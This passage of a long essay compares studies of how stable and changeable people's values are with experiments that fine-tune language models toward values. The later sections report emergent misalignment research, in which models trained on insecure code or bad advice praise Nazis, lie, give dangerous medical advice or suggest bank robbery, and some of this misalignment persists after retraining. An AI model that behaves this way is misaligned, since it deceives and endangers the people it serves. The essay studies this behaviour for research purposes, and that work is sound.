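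The differences between models were small compared with the variation among conversations. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* points out that the four scales together captured only 15 per cent of the variation in values that remained after the adjustments, so they leave out most of what changes from one conversation to the next.

### Statistics that work for both

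Experience sampling and conversation logs both produce many observations of each system, so researchers could calculate the same three statistics from them.

| Statistic | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Spread within the system (W) | Standard deviation of one person's reports around their average | Standard deviation of one model's conversations around its average |
| Difference from other systems (B) | Standard deviation of people's averages | Standard deviation of models' averages |
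| Stability of the average | Correlation between people's averages in two periods | Correlation between models' averages in two periods, with the weights unchanged |

Anthropic's figures allow a rough calculation of how much of the variance comes from differences between models. On the scale from deference to caution, measured in standard deviations across all conversations, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 towards deference, Opus 4.6 0.09 towards deference, and Opus 4.7 0.24 towards caution. The standard deviation of these three averages is about 0.17, so differences between models account for roughly 0.17², or 3 per cent, of the total variance. The corresponding figure for differences between Fleeson's students, inferred from his correlation of 0.9, is about 20 per cent.

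By this measure, the models differed less from one another than the students did, relative to how much each varied. But all three models came from Anthropic, which trained them towards similar characters, so they are probably more like siblings than unrelated students. Anthropic also chose the scales to capture variation among conversations, which tends to make differences between models look small by comparison.

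A small difference between models can still be very stable. With B² at 0.03 and W² at 0.97, Epstein's formula gives a reliability of 0.9 at about 300 conversations. Fleeson needed about 35 reports per student for the same reliability, but a popular assistant has 300 conversations almost immediately. An average over many conversations could therefore dependably describe a model even if a single conversation reveals little about it. Fleeson concluded much the same about people.

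The third statistic is missing for models. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their single week of data can't show patterns over time. If the weights stay fixed, a model's average can shift only by chance or because its users, their requests or its instructions have changed.

Anthropic's data include two successive versions of one model. Opus 4.7 was 0.33 standard deviations further towards caution than Opus 4.6. This isn't directly comparable to the rise of about 0.4 standard deviations in conservation values among the German activists over 18 years, because the activists' figure is relative to differences between people and the models' figure to differences between conversations. Dividing both changes by W, or both by B, would make them comparable.

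### Who chooses the situation, and who does the coding

People partly choose the situations in which psychologists observe them. A sociable student goes to more parties, and the parties make her more talkative, so if her average talkativeness is steady, that reflects consistent choices as well as consistent reactions. Claude's users choose its situations, so if thousands of them started asking for relationship advice instead of help with essays, its average behavior could change considerably without any change to the model.

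One solution is to compare how systems respond to the same feature of a situation. Beckmann and colleagues did this for 346 Australian professionals by estimating a separate slope for each person:

behaviour = a + b × (feature of the situation) + everything else

Here a is how the person behaves when the feature is at zero, and b is how strongly they respond to the feature. One person may become much more conscientious as a task becomes more demanding, while another hardly changes. The slopes, b, were relatively stable over time and across settings. Researchers could also estimate b for a model, for example by measuring how much its caution increases with the risk in a request. A stable slope might be better evidence of a lasting priority than a stable average, because it depends less on which situations come up.

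Another solution is to give every model the same situations. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) collected 1,440 responses from each of ten models to written scenarios in which values conflict. This removes the influence of users, but the scenarios are no longer a record of ordinary use. The study also compared the models' self-ratings on Schwartz's portrait questionnaire with ratings by GPT-4o as judge, and found an average correlation of 0.874. This agreement gives some support to machine coding, but it doesn't show that the models' questionnaire answers match what they do.

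Records of people and models also differ in who describes the behaviour. Skimina's participants reported what mattered to them, which they may have misjudged or wanted to present favourably. Another copy of Claude inferred what mattered to Claude from the text, and it may be quick to see helpfulness because it was trained to be helpful. According to The Decoder, Anthropic checked the 2026 labels by hand and with 800 translated conversations, but did not rule out remaining bias between languages. Even within *Values in the Wild*, the two sides of a conversation are not comparable, because Huang and colleagues recorded both stated and implied values for Claude but only stated values for users, to protect their privacy.

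Researchers could avoid most of these problems by studying people who do a job similar to the model's. A company could match chat logs from its human support staff and its AI assistant by type of request, then give both sets to the same coder without revealing which was which. Both the staff and the model would be working on imposed tasks, and the coder would be judging text in both cases. The results would describe people only at work, but W, B and b would be on the same scale for staff and model.

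Even then, the logs would not show why an average changed. In *Whole Trait Theory* (2014), Fleeson and Jayawickreme distinguish describing a trait, as a distribution of behaviour, from explaining what produces it. A support worker whose replies become more cautious in March may have come to care more about customers' safety, or her manager may have started reading her chats. Opus 4.7's greater caution may come from changes to its character training, from a side effect of training for something else, or from requests that differ in ways Anthropic's adjustments did not account for.

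## Experiments that try to change people's values

Since the 1960s, psychologists have run experiments that try to change people's values and then check whether they changed, mostly on students and mostly in a single session. These experiments are the closest human counterpart to fine-tuning a model towards a chosen value, and many succeed, judging by the usual questionnaires. Half an hour of exercises can change people's ratings of a value about as much as the German activists' ratings of conservation changed over 18 years. Either people's values are much easier to change than most of us think, or ratings taken soon after the exercises measure something that falls short of a value.

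### Bardi and Goodwin's two routes

Bardi and Goodwin, in *The Dual Route to Value Change*, first explain why values are usually stable. They treat a value as a central schema, a mental structure people use to interpret what happens to them. People tend to remember events that fit their schemas, and to forget events that don't or reinterpret them until they do. Most people have also never had to argue for their values, so they rarely question them.

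A value change needs some event to start it, and can then take an automatic or an effortful route. On the automatic route, a cue activates a value without the person noticing. Bardi and Goodwin imagine a woman who has just moved from a collectivistic culture to an individualistic one, and whose flatmate invites her to a spa. Because the flatmate asks in the local language, the woman thinks of the pleasures of a spa and not its cost. She has little chance to resist because she doesn't know anything is influencing her. On the effortful route, something makes a person reconsider how much a value matters. They may well decide they were right all along, especially if they already have arguments for their view.

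Bardi and Goodwin list five things that can set off a change:

- Priming: a cue brings a value to mind.
- Adaptation: a new job, country or family role rewards some values and frustrates others.
- Identification: someone takes on the values of a group they have joined or a person they admire.
- Consistency maintenance: someone notices that their values clash with their behaviour or their picture of themselves, and adjusts the values.
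- Direct persuasion: a teacher, employer or campaign argues for a value.

They doubt that direct persuasion accounts for most value change, because people notice it and push back.

By either route, the first change usually fades, because the person goes back to living mostly on habit and the old schema is still stronger. For the change to last, the same cue or challenge has to recur, as when an immigrant hears the new language every day. Bardi and Goodwin allow that a single event can be enough if it leads the person to think hard about the value and connect it to many parts of their life.

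They define value change as any change in how someone rates or ranks a value on a questionnaire, including a temporary response to an experiment. By that definition, ChatGPT's values changed when Kovač and colleagues put the questions into C++ code. A writer who says that people's values resist change, and means their lasting priorities, is therefore using a stricter definition than many psychologists who study value change.

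Bardi and Goodwin give an example that resembles changing a model's prompt. Chinese participants who were fluent in English gave individualistic values higher priority when they answered Schwartz's survey in English than others did when they answered in Chinese. Different people took the two versions, so we can't tell how far any one person would have shifted. Bardi and Goodwin also cite a study of bicultural people whose descriptions of their personalities shifted with cultural cues, while their order relative to one another stayed much the same. This study provides some of the evidence about people across contexts that the long-term panels lack, though it concerns personality rather than values.

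### Bringing a value to mind or making it matter more

*Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a value's accessibility, or how readily it comes to mind, from its importance. A song about a beach holiday can make a listener think about pleasure without making them care more about it. Most experiments on accessibility use priming and then measure behaviour, without asking participants how much the value matters to them.

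In *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues ran several such experiments. People primed with achievement values did better at a puzzle and gave the experimenter less help. Priming with benevolence had the opposite effects. This can happen without anyone acquiring a new priority. Most people already care about both doing well and being helpful, and the prime affected which one they had in mind.

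Accessibility and importance are harder to separate in practice than by definition. Russo and colleagues point out that people will probably rate a value higher than they otherwise would if they are asked about their priorities just after a cue has activated it. We would therefore expect an increase in either accessibility or importance to raise ratings taken five minutes after an exercise. A higher rating weeks later, in a setting with nothing to remind people of the exercise, is much better evidence that the value has become more important.

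### Twenty-five experiments, mostly on students

Russo and colleagues searched for experiments that tried to change how important Schwartz's values are to people, and found 14 articles, published between 1998 and 2019, that reported 25 experiments. The samples ranged from 4 to 276 people, mostly female undergraduates. Most of the experiments tried to strengthen self-transcendence values, such as equality and helpfulness. Seven of the 25 took no measurements before the intervention, and Russo and colleagues could tell for only two whether any change had lasted.

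The methods varied widely. Some researchers asked people to list their reasons for caring about a value, or to think about their own death. German teenagers rated universalism higher (d = 0.40) and conservation lower (d = 0.53) after watching scenes from the film *Into the Wild*. Russo and colleagues report significant changes throughout, usually small to medium. They warn that journals often don't publish failed experiments, so the true success rate is probably lower.

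By far the largest effects came from a 180-day simulation of life in space, during which benevolence rose and universalism fell by about two standard deviations each. Russo and colleagues take this as evidence that adaptation is the most effective of the five facilitators. But the simulation had only four participants and no control group. A quarrel between two people in a sealed cabin could shift a four-person average a long way, so I would not draw conclusions from this result.

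Maio and colleagues' first experiment is more informative, because it tested how broadly a change spreads. They asked 175 students at Cardiff University to rank 16 values, then showed most of them a made-up ranking attributed to the university's students. For one group, this ranking put loyalty, equality, helpfulness and a world at peace at the top. The students compared it with their own, read a flattering description of people with such priorities, and wrote down why their fellow students might hold them. Then they ranked 16 other values.

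In that group, the new self-transcendence values, such as forgiveness and social justice, ranked an average of 2.34 places higher than the old ones had. Self-enhancement values, such as wealth and authority, ranked 2.60 places lower. Both differences were close to zero in the control group. Some values have to fall in a ranking when others rise, but that doesn't explain why nearly all the fall was in the values that Schwartz's theory places opposite self-transcendence. The students seem to have changed their answers about a whole family of values after reading about four of them.

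That is a kind of transfer, from the values in the exercise to values outside it. But the students did everything in one session, so the effect only had to last that long. They had also just learned what their peers supposedly admired, and may have wanted to fit in. Maio and colleagues excluded the nine participants who voiced any suspicion, but this would not have removed students who wanted to fit in and suspected nothing.

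### Half an hour on helping others

Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014), in *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others*, avoided false information about other people's values and checked whether the change lasted. They ran three experiments with 142 undergraduates in all. Each student in the benevolence group spent about 30 minutes on four tasks, which Russo and colleagues describe:

1. The student read scientific evidence about the benefits of focusing on others, and about how many people do so.
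2. The student went through a checklist of common kind acts, such as offering a suggestion to a friend, and would normally find that they had done a good many of them.
3. The student recalled an occasion when they had helped someone and wrote about it.
4. The student wrote an essay to persuade a panel of reviewers that it is important to be benevolent.

The essay relies on self-persuasion. Someone who has just made the best case they can for kindness may conclude that they believe it. The control group did equivalent tasks about how flexible personality is, so both groups spent about the same time reading, remembering and arguing.

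In the first experiment, with American students, the benevolence group came to rate benevolence as more important (d = 0.53). In the second, in Israel, the benevolence group did so too and was also more willing to volunteer (d = 0.64). In the third, Arieli and colleagues measured the students' values before the intervention and again four weeks later, and the benevolence group still rated benevolence higher than at the start (d = 0.43).

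This is about the best evidence that a short, honest exercise can change what people say matters to them for more than a few hours, but it is weak. The third experiment had 29 students in each group, and even if we treat 0.43 as a change within one group, its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.8. The effect's persistence would be 0.43 / 0.53, or about 0.8, but the two figures come from different students because the third experiment had no measurement straight after the tasks. The students may also have remembered arguing for benevolence and wanted to be consistent, though on Bardi and Goodwin's account that is one of the ways values really change.

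### Rokeach and the students who ranked freedom above equality

The most impressive evidence of lasting change is much older. Starting in 1966, the psychologist Milton Rokeach and his colleagues at Michigan State University tried to change people's values by making them dissatisfied with themselves. Rokeach wanted to show people a contradiction in their own values that they had not noticed. Other researchers had induced people to act against their attitudes, or told them that someone they admired disagreed with them.

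Students first ranked a list of values that included freedom and equality, and most put freedom well above equality. According to Brown's 1972 thesis *Attitude Change and Values*, which tested variations of the method, Rokeach's message was that this ranking meant they valued freedom for themselves but not for others, and that people who opposed civil rights showed the largest gap between the two rankings. A student who thought of herself as fair-minded could resolve the contradiction by ranking equality higher. Bardi and Goodwin report that the size of the change did not depend on whether students accepted this interpretation, which suggests that the method didn't work by argument alone.

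In *The Nature of Human Values* (1973), Rokeach reported that, more than a year later, the students who had received the message still ranked equality higher than they had at the start. He also measured their behaviour. Months after the session, every student received a letter from the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights organisation, inviting them to join for a small fee. The letter did not mention the experiment. Students who had received the message were more likely than the control group to reply or join, and the same was true when a second letter went out about a year after the first.

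Replying to a letter takes little effort, but the student chose to do it at home, with no experimenter in the room, long after a session of under an hour. By the standards used so far, the effect was lasting and at least somewhat broad. In 1979, Rokeach and Sandra Ball-Rokeach tried the same idea on the public with a half-hour television programme, *The Great American Values Test*. People who watched it without interruption later gave several times as much money to related causes as people who had not watched. But people chose whether to watch, so those who did may have been more generous or more interested to begin with.

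The method is limited by what a person already cares about, and this limit matters for the comparison with models. It sets one thing the person cares about against another, and their self-image determines which one changes. Rokeach could make equality more important to students who already wanted to be fair, but it is far from obvious that he could have made them care about the sales of the Arden. A developer can fine-tune a model towards the Arden about as easily as towards equality.

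### Newer follow-ups

Later studies that checked for lasting effects have had mixed results. *Exploration of children's value patterns in relation to environmental education programmes* (Kelly, Bouman and colleagues, 2023) followed New Zealand pupils aged 14 to 16 through a course on values and the environment. The course took 16 to 20 hours, far longer than Arieli and colleagues' tasks, and drew on the finding that people may change their values when they have to explain them. The pupils' average rating of caring for nature was 5.43 out of 7 both before and straight after the course, and 5.42 three months later. The pupils did say they had become more likely to discuss environmental issues with their peers, but too few pupils in the comparison classes completed the surveys for us to be sure that the course caused this.

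The course asked pupils to explore their values without telling them which to adopt, so it was not quite a failed attempt at persuasion. In *A web-based prosocial intervention can shape adolescents' values*, Russo, Döring and Barni (2023) targeted particular values, using tasks much like Arieli and colleagues'. They worked with 140 Italian high school students during the COVID-19 pandemic and hoped to strengthen both self-transcendence and conservation, but only conservation rose compared with the control group. They suggest that during lockdowns it was easier to care for others by following rules than by being close to them. This may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and benevolence, one of the self-transcendence values, did not rise.

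People's surroundings may also have helped in the other study in the 2022 review with a long follow-up. Hirose, a Japanese researcher, asked people to imagine how they would feel if they achieved each value. Their ratings rose immediately, but three months later the rise remained for only three values: protecting the environment, social justice and social order. Russo and colleagues think political rhetoric in Japan at the time may have kept reinforcing the last two. If so, the study supports Bardi and Goodwin's view that a change needs repetition, but is weaker evidence of what the exercise could do by itself.

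Some interventions aim to change behaviour more than ratings. Baumsteiger (2019), in *What the World Needs Now*, had young people watch an uplifting video, do kind things and reflect on how these related to their values. In an experiment with 116 adolescents and young adults, this increased helpful behaviour and empathy, and the gains remained at a later check. Practising the behaviour may have mattered as much as any change in values.

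### Prisoners under coercive persuasion

Most of these researchers worked with their participants for a few hours or less, and only the space simulation took people out of their ordinary lives. A developer, by contrast, controls everything that a model sees in training. The closest human case is how Chinese communists treated prisoners in the early 1950s, which the psychologist Edgar Schein called coercive persuasion.

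The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton described Chinese thought reform in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), after interviewing 25 Westerners who had come out of Chinese prisons and 15 Chinese who had been through similar programmes. Guards put a new prisoner in a cell with others who were further along in their reform, and who denounced him for hours. Interrogators kept him awake and demanded a confession. Conditions improved when he began to confess, and months or years of group study and self-criticism followed. Nearly all the Westerners confessed to something, often to spying they had not done, but only a few came out expressing their captors' views with apparent conviction. Many were confused for a time, and most of those Lifton contacted again some years later had moved further away from communism.

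Schein found a similar gap between behaviour and belief among American soldiers captured in the Korean War. Their captors got a fair amount of cooperation but converted very few of them. Julius Segal studied the records of 579 returned soldiers for the US Army and classed about 15 per cent as collaborators and 5 per cent as resisters, with the rest in between. Of more than 4,000 American prisoners who survived, 21 (about half of one per cent) refused to go home. Some of them probably feared punishment for collaborating, and most eventually returned to the United States.

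The samples are too weak to show that people's values survive even total control of their surroundings. Nobody measured the prisoners' values before their capture. Soldiers who might face a court martial had good reason to deny any sympathy for communism, and so did civilians returning to 1950s America. Lifton's Chinese interviewees had left for Hong Kong, so he could not meet the people whom the programme had persuaded to stay. Everyone he did meet had also left the environment that was supposed to keep the new views in place. If repetition sustains a changed value, release from prison resembles deleting a system prompt, and people's views after release don't show what another ten years inside would have done.

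The prisoners still show that outputs can be misleading evidence of a person's values. Their captors controlled what they heard, whom they talked to and when they slept. They obtained fluent confessions and correct answers in study sessions, and someone who judged only by those answers would have counted many of the prisoners as converts.

### How far deliberate change has gone

When the human experiments work, they typically move ratings by around half a standard deviation, enough to take an average person past about 19 in every 100 of their peers on one value. They shift emphasis among things that people already care about, and none of the controlled experiments reversed anyone's priorities. Maio and colleagues' ranking study suggests that the shift can spread to related values within a session, and Rokeach's letters suggest that it can affect behaviour outside the session. Among the controlled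 studies in the 2022 review, the longest effect clearly maintained across the target value lasted four weeks. The evidence that effects can last more than a year comes from one research programme on American students in the 1960s.

Researchers have not run the experiments that would most resemble fine-tuning. They have mostly pushed people towards values that their society already admires, such as equality and kindness, so we can learn little from the results about how easily somebody could give a person a lasting priority that is unwelcome or arbitrary. A study could repeat an intervention every week for a year, then stop and test the participants in unrelated situations, with someone arguing against the new value in some of them. Researchers are unlikely to try this with a value such as greed, for good ethical reasons.

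## Experiments that retrain models

Researchers can fine-tune a language model towards almost any priority, test it on unrelated tasks and then try to undo the training. They are unlikely to do the same with human volunteers, for example by spending a year trying to make them greedy. The experiments on models confirm that a short training run can change much of what a model does. It is less clear that the training changes a value, because the effects often depend on how the training examples are worded, or could be explained equally well by a new belief or persona.

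### What one training step does

Each fine-tuning step adds ηg to the weights, where η is the step size and g = ∇ log p_θ(y | x) lists how strongly a small increase in each weight would raise the log-probability of the chosen answer, y, to the prompt x. But the same weights also produce every other answer the model gives. If g′ is the corresponding list for another answer, y′, to another prompt, x′, then for a small step

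change in log p_θ(y′ | x′) ≈ η(g · g′)

where g · g′ means multiplying the two lists weight by weight and adding up the results.

Suppose a network has three weights and a learning rate of η = 0.01. The gradient of the log-probability is g = (2, 1, 0) for the trained answer and g′ = (1, 0, 3) for another answer. Then g · g = 5 and g · g′ = 2, so one training step makes the trained answer about 5 per cent more probable and the other answer about 2 per cent more probable. The other answer changes, even though the network wasn't trained on it, because both answers depend on the first weight. If g · g′ were zero, the other answer's probability would stay about the same.

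How far the effects of training spread therefore depends on how the network already computes its answers, and a developer can't tell that from the training examples. Fine-tuning the shop assistant to push the Arden might only strengthen a link between vacuum cleaners and a brand name. It might instead bring out the persona of a pushy salesman, who would oversell carpets too, or weaken whatever makes the model consider customers' interests. If all three changes make the training answers equally probable, the training objective does not distinguish between them.

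To see how a change of persona can change a model's behaviour, suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers as an honest assistant 99 per cent of the time and as a crook 1 per cent of the time. The assistant gives a certain kind of bad advice in 1 per cent of its answers and the crook in 80 per cent, so the advice appears in 1.8 per cent of all answers (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.80). Training could raise this to 72 per cent by teaching the honest assistant to give that one kind of bad advice. It could also do so by making the model answer as the crook 90 per cent of the time, which would change its answers on every subject where crooks and honest assistants differ. Real networks don't contain a list of characters with fixed shares, but several of the results below look more like the second change than the first.

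Many researchers leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of numbers added to those weights. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or nearly 17 million numbers, a typical adapter needs about 131,000. Deleting the adapter restores the original model exactly.

### Lowering one value on a questionnaire

In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) came closest to the human questionnaire experiments. They wrote 594 statements expressing Schwartz's ten values, turned them into 16,000 survey questions by varying the instructions, and had three fairly small models rate them from 1 to 6. To lower a value, they changed its ratings to 1, kept the model's own ratings for the other nine, and trained an adapter on the result. They also trained a control adapter on the model's unchanged ratings.

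On statements that were not in the training data, ratings of the lowered value fell by an average of 2.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model, while those of the other values moved by 0.2 to 0.6. But a student drilled to answer 1 would show the same drop, so it matters more whether anything besides the ratings changed.

Nie and colleagues tested this on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, someone who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a struggling friend a large sum. A model less committed to security should be more likely to side with the friend. GPT-4o labelled each post with the value at stake and the verdict that a lower commitment to that value should make more likely. Two people checked 290 posts and found the labels mostly reasonable. The gain in the table adds one point for each percentage point of probability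 that moved to the expected verdict, subtracts one for each that moved to the opposite verdict, and adds half a point for each that moved to the remaining option. Moving 10 percentage points from the opposite verdict to the expected one therefore gives a gain of 20.

| Value lowered in training | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Achievement | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
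| Security | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Benevolence | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Universalism | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Power | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |

Five values transferred in all three models, though by very different amounts. Conformity transferred in none. Nie and colleagues noticed that three-quarters of their conformity statements were about following rules or showing restraint, while statements about most other values described doing something. When they reworded the conformity statements as actions, the gains became slightly positive in all three models. When they reworded the universalism statements in the opposite direction, Qwen's gain fell from 14.6 to −11.8.

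This counts against the idea that the training lowered a value in the ordinary sense. If Anna stopped caring about other people's welfare, it shouldn't matter whether she first admitted it when asked about helping or about respect. But some of the effect reached quite different tasks. All three models scored lower in text-based adventure games that reward points after Nie and colleagues lowered achievement. A model that cared less about success would score lower, but so would one playing a character with little ambition. Lowering power had no consistent effect. Nie and colleagues did not train the models further, so we don't know how much of these changes would survive further training.

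### Adding a value by rewarding it

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, define values as behavioural traits that can show in a model's text, which is looser than a lasting priority. They chose 15, including honesty, creativity and deception, and tried to strengthen each one with preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers. For a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻, their method minimises

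−log σ( β [ log (p_θ(y⁺ | x) / p_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log (p_θ(y⁻ | x) / p_ref(y⁻ | x)) ] )

Here p_ref is the model before this training, and σ turns its input into a number between 0 and 1. The quantity in square brackets measures how much training has favoured the better answer over the worse one. A larger β makes the loss level off sooner, so the model stays closer to p_ref.

Arora and colleagues selected pairs of answers from existing datasets. Only one answer in each pair expressed the target value, and they always treated that one as better. They trained eight models, some of which were base models, which had only learned to continue text, while others were already assistants. They asked each model to write thousands of texts on political issues and had another model label the values in them. For five of the eight models, the table gives the percentage of texts that expressed the target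 value, averaged over the 15 values.

| Model | No change | Instruction in the prompt | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, base | 1.4 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 27.4 |
| Mistral, base | 1.6 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 26.2 |
| Llama 3.1, assistant | 2.8 | 16.2 | 4.3 | 21.5 |
| OLMo 2, assistant | 2.7 | 53.8 | 3.9 | 56.4 |
| Mistral, assistant | 2.8 | 42.9 | 4.5 | 48.8 |

In the assistants, one line in the prompt had a large effect, while training alone had almost none. So retraining doesn't always change a model's behaviour more than prompting does. But the training may just have been weak, since these figures use β = 0.1. When Arora and colleagues reduced β to 0.01 and kept the instruction in the prompt, the share of texts expressing honesty rose from 25 to 59 per cent on average across all the models.

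Strengthening one value often changed others. Models trained and prompted to be creative also expressed innovation, and those trained and prompted for justice expressed fairness. Maio and colleagues found a similar pattern in students, who changed a whole family of values after reading about four of them. But some of the effect in models may come from the labels, since a labeller who finds a text creative will probably find it innovative too. The labels don't explain the effect on safety as easily. Models trained and prompted for honesty or empathy refused more harmful requests than before, while those trained and prompted for creativity refused fewer than before, and fewer than those trained and prompted for deception or violence. The creativity models may have started to treat the requests as writing exercises, without becoming less averse to harm. Because Arora and colleagues measured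 these side effects with the instruction still in the prompt, we can't tell how much the changed weights contributed.

### When a model's opinions form

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the values that language models expressed while being trained to become assistants. They started with four base models from the Llama and Qwen families and, at regular points during training, asked each one 550 questions on 11 topics. They used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or staying neutral. For each stage of training, they measured how much the probability of each stance changed, and how much of the stage had passed before that probability came close to its highest or lowest point.

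Bhatia and colleagues found that models' opinions formed early, during fine-tuning on sample conversations. When they trained a small Llama model on conversations between people and GPT-3.5, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first 9 per cent of the training steps. When they trained the same model on machine-written instructions and answers instead, it became 15 points more supportive of immigration. The purpose of both datasets was to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them views on immigration.

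Bhatia and colleagues report that later preference training on two popular datasets did little to change these stances, although one method, SimPO, raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. They attribute the small changes to the data, because the better and worse answers in such datasets differ mostly in style and length. To test this, they generated pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. With these data, the method that Arora and colleagues used raised support for immigration by 53 points when it rewarded support. When it rewarded opposition, the model moved only part of the way in that direction, because it had rarely given opposing answers before. A third method, PPO, moved the stance by 2 points at most, because it penalises any departure from the starting model.

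A model's opinions can therefore survive much further training, but mostly because the training doesn't push against them or because the developer penalizes change. People resist change in other ways, for example by arguing back. The partial reversal is more like the human experiments, where Rokeach also found it easier to build on something people already cared about.

Bhatia and colleagues call these stances evidence of underlying values, but the neutral answers may reflect only a style of answering. GPT-3.5 often declined to take sides, and a model that copied this habit may have adopted a cautious persona without acquiring any priority that would guide it outside political questions.

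### Reactions to a late bus

A change of belief can alter behaviour as much as a change of value can. The clearest example is *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which starts from Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy. According to the theory, a core belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", shapes a person's passing thoughts, what they notice, how they explain events and whether they try.

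Wu and colleagues trained ten models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. GPT-4o had written the reactions from the point of view of someone who believed they were worthless, worthy, unlovable, lovable, incapable or capable. The reactions rarely contained words naming the belief. The models also answered a questionnaire in which each question had six possible replies, one for each belief. Before training, models chose the reply matching a given belief 16.7 per cent of the time on average on five kinds of question that the training did not cover, such as why something had happened. Training raised this by 14 to 24 percentage points.

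During training, the prompt described the model as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. When Wu and colleagues removed this prompt, or replaced it with the usual line about being a helpful assistant, 44 to 88 per cent of the shift remained. The shift therefore persisted across roles, though the models were evidently more "incapable" with the counsellor prompt than without it.

Training also changed some unrelated behaviour. On factual questions that both versions could answer correctly, models trained on the incapable reactions chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often as those trained on the capable ones. They also gave up more readily when told that an answer was wrong. Models trained on worthlessness stated fewer needs of their own, but training on being unlovable had no clear effect of its own on behaviour. None of the beliefs changed how readily models conformed,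 and all the models still refused at least 94 per cent of harmful requests.

The model that says "I don't know" may care as much as before about giving correct answers but now expect to get them wrong. An employee who lost confidence in her knowledge of vacuum cleaners would also stop recommending them, and nobody would say her values had changed.

The training may not have changed even a belief. The models' judgements of other people shifted about as much as their judgements of themselves. When Wu and colleagues adjusted for how likely one Llama model was to produce each reply in a neutral situation, its shift fell from over 20 points to 6.1 and no longer matched the particular belief. This suggests that much of the training made certain sentences more likely whatever the question. Wu and colleagues use "belief" only for a pattern of responses, and they did not test how the models respond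 to contrary evidence, which people's core beliefs tend to resist.

### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards the models sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models.

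Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on the same insecure code with requests that gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a class. Neither caused broad misbehaviour on ordinary questions. The second comparison is especially informative because the answers were identical, but a different sort of assistant would give them. A malicious assistant would slip a flaw into someone's program without telling them, while a helpful one would supply the same code to a teacher who asked for it.

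Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same spread after training on bad advice about health, law, money and other subjects. After learning to give wrong advice on car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly with suggestions such as robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Wang and colleagues' explanation resembles the example of the crook. The text a network first learns from contains many malicious characters, and answering as one of them makes the bad advice more probable, but these characters also do other bad things. In support of this, models that reason in writing before they answer sometimes described themselves as having a "bad boy" persona after being rewarded for bad answers. Wang and colleagues also located patterns of internal activity that correspond to such characters, and Vetter,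 Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four other models.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes emergent misalignment as the erosion of earlier safety training. Erosion can't fully explain it, because Wang and colleagues produced about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. The idea that the model takes on a complete new persona may also be too simple. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training also damages a model's ability to play different characters and keep them distinct.

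How the training text is presented seems to matter as much as what it is about. Vetter and colleagues traced the malicious patterns to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on those pages did not reliably make them misbehave, but fine-tuning them on questions and answers based on the same pages did. Similarly, Wu and colleagues got a larger shift when the gloomy reactions were the model's own replies than when they were someone else's reported thoughts. Reading about villains doesn't usually make people behave like them either, and the students in Arieli and colleagues' study also had to argue for kindness in their own words.

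A persona can have its own values, so the persona explanation doesn't rule out a change of values. But the misaligned models did not behave like people with firmly evil priorities. Wu and colleagues tested some of these models for comparison and got misaligned answers to only 9 to 17 per cent of questions. The other answers were acceptable or not bad enough to count as misaligned, which is hard to reconcile with a priority that guides choices in most situations.

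### Undoing the damage

Reversing the change took very little training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it again on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only one ambiguous answer still counted as misaligned. The same number of steps on correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, left misalignment at 0.5 per cent.

By the end, though, the model repaired with secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in the original subject undoes the bad training, while training in another subject mainly stops it from spreading. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviour was still above its original level after 180 steps.

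Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked more closely for misalignment that remained after retraining. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. When they told it to format its answers as Python code, 0.41 per cent were misaligned, compared with none from a model that had not been trained on the insecure code. This rate is very low, and nearly all the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions, but it shows that the retrained model still differed slightly from the original.

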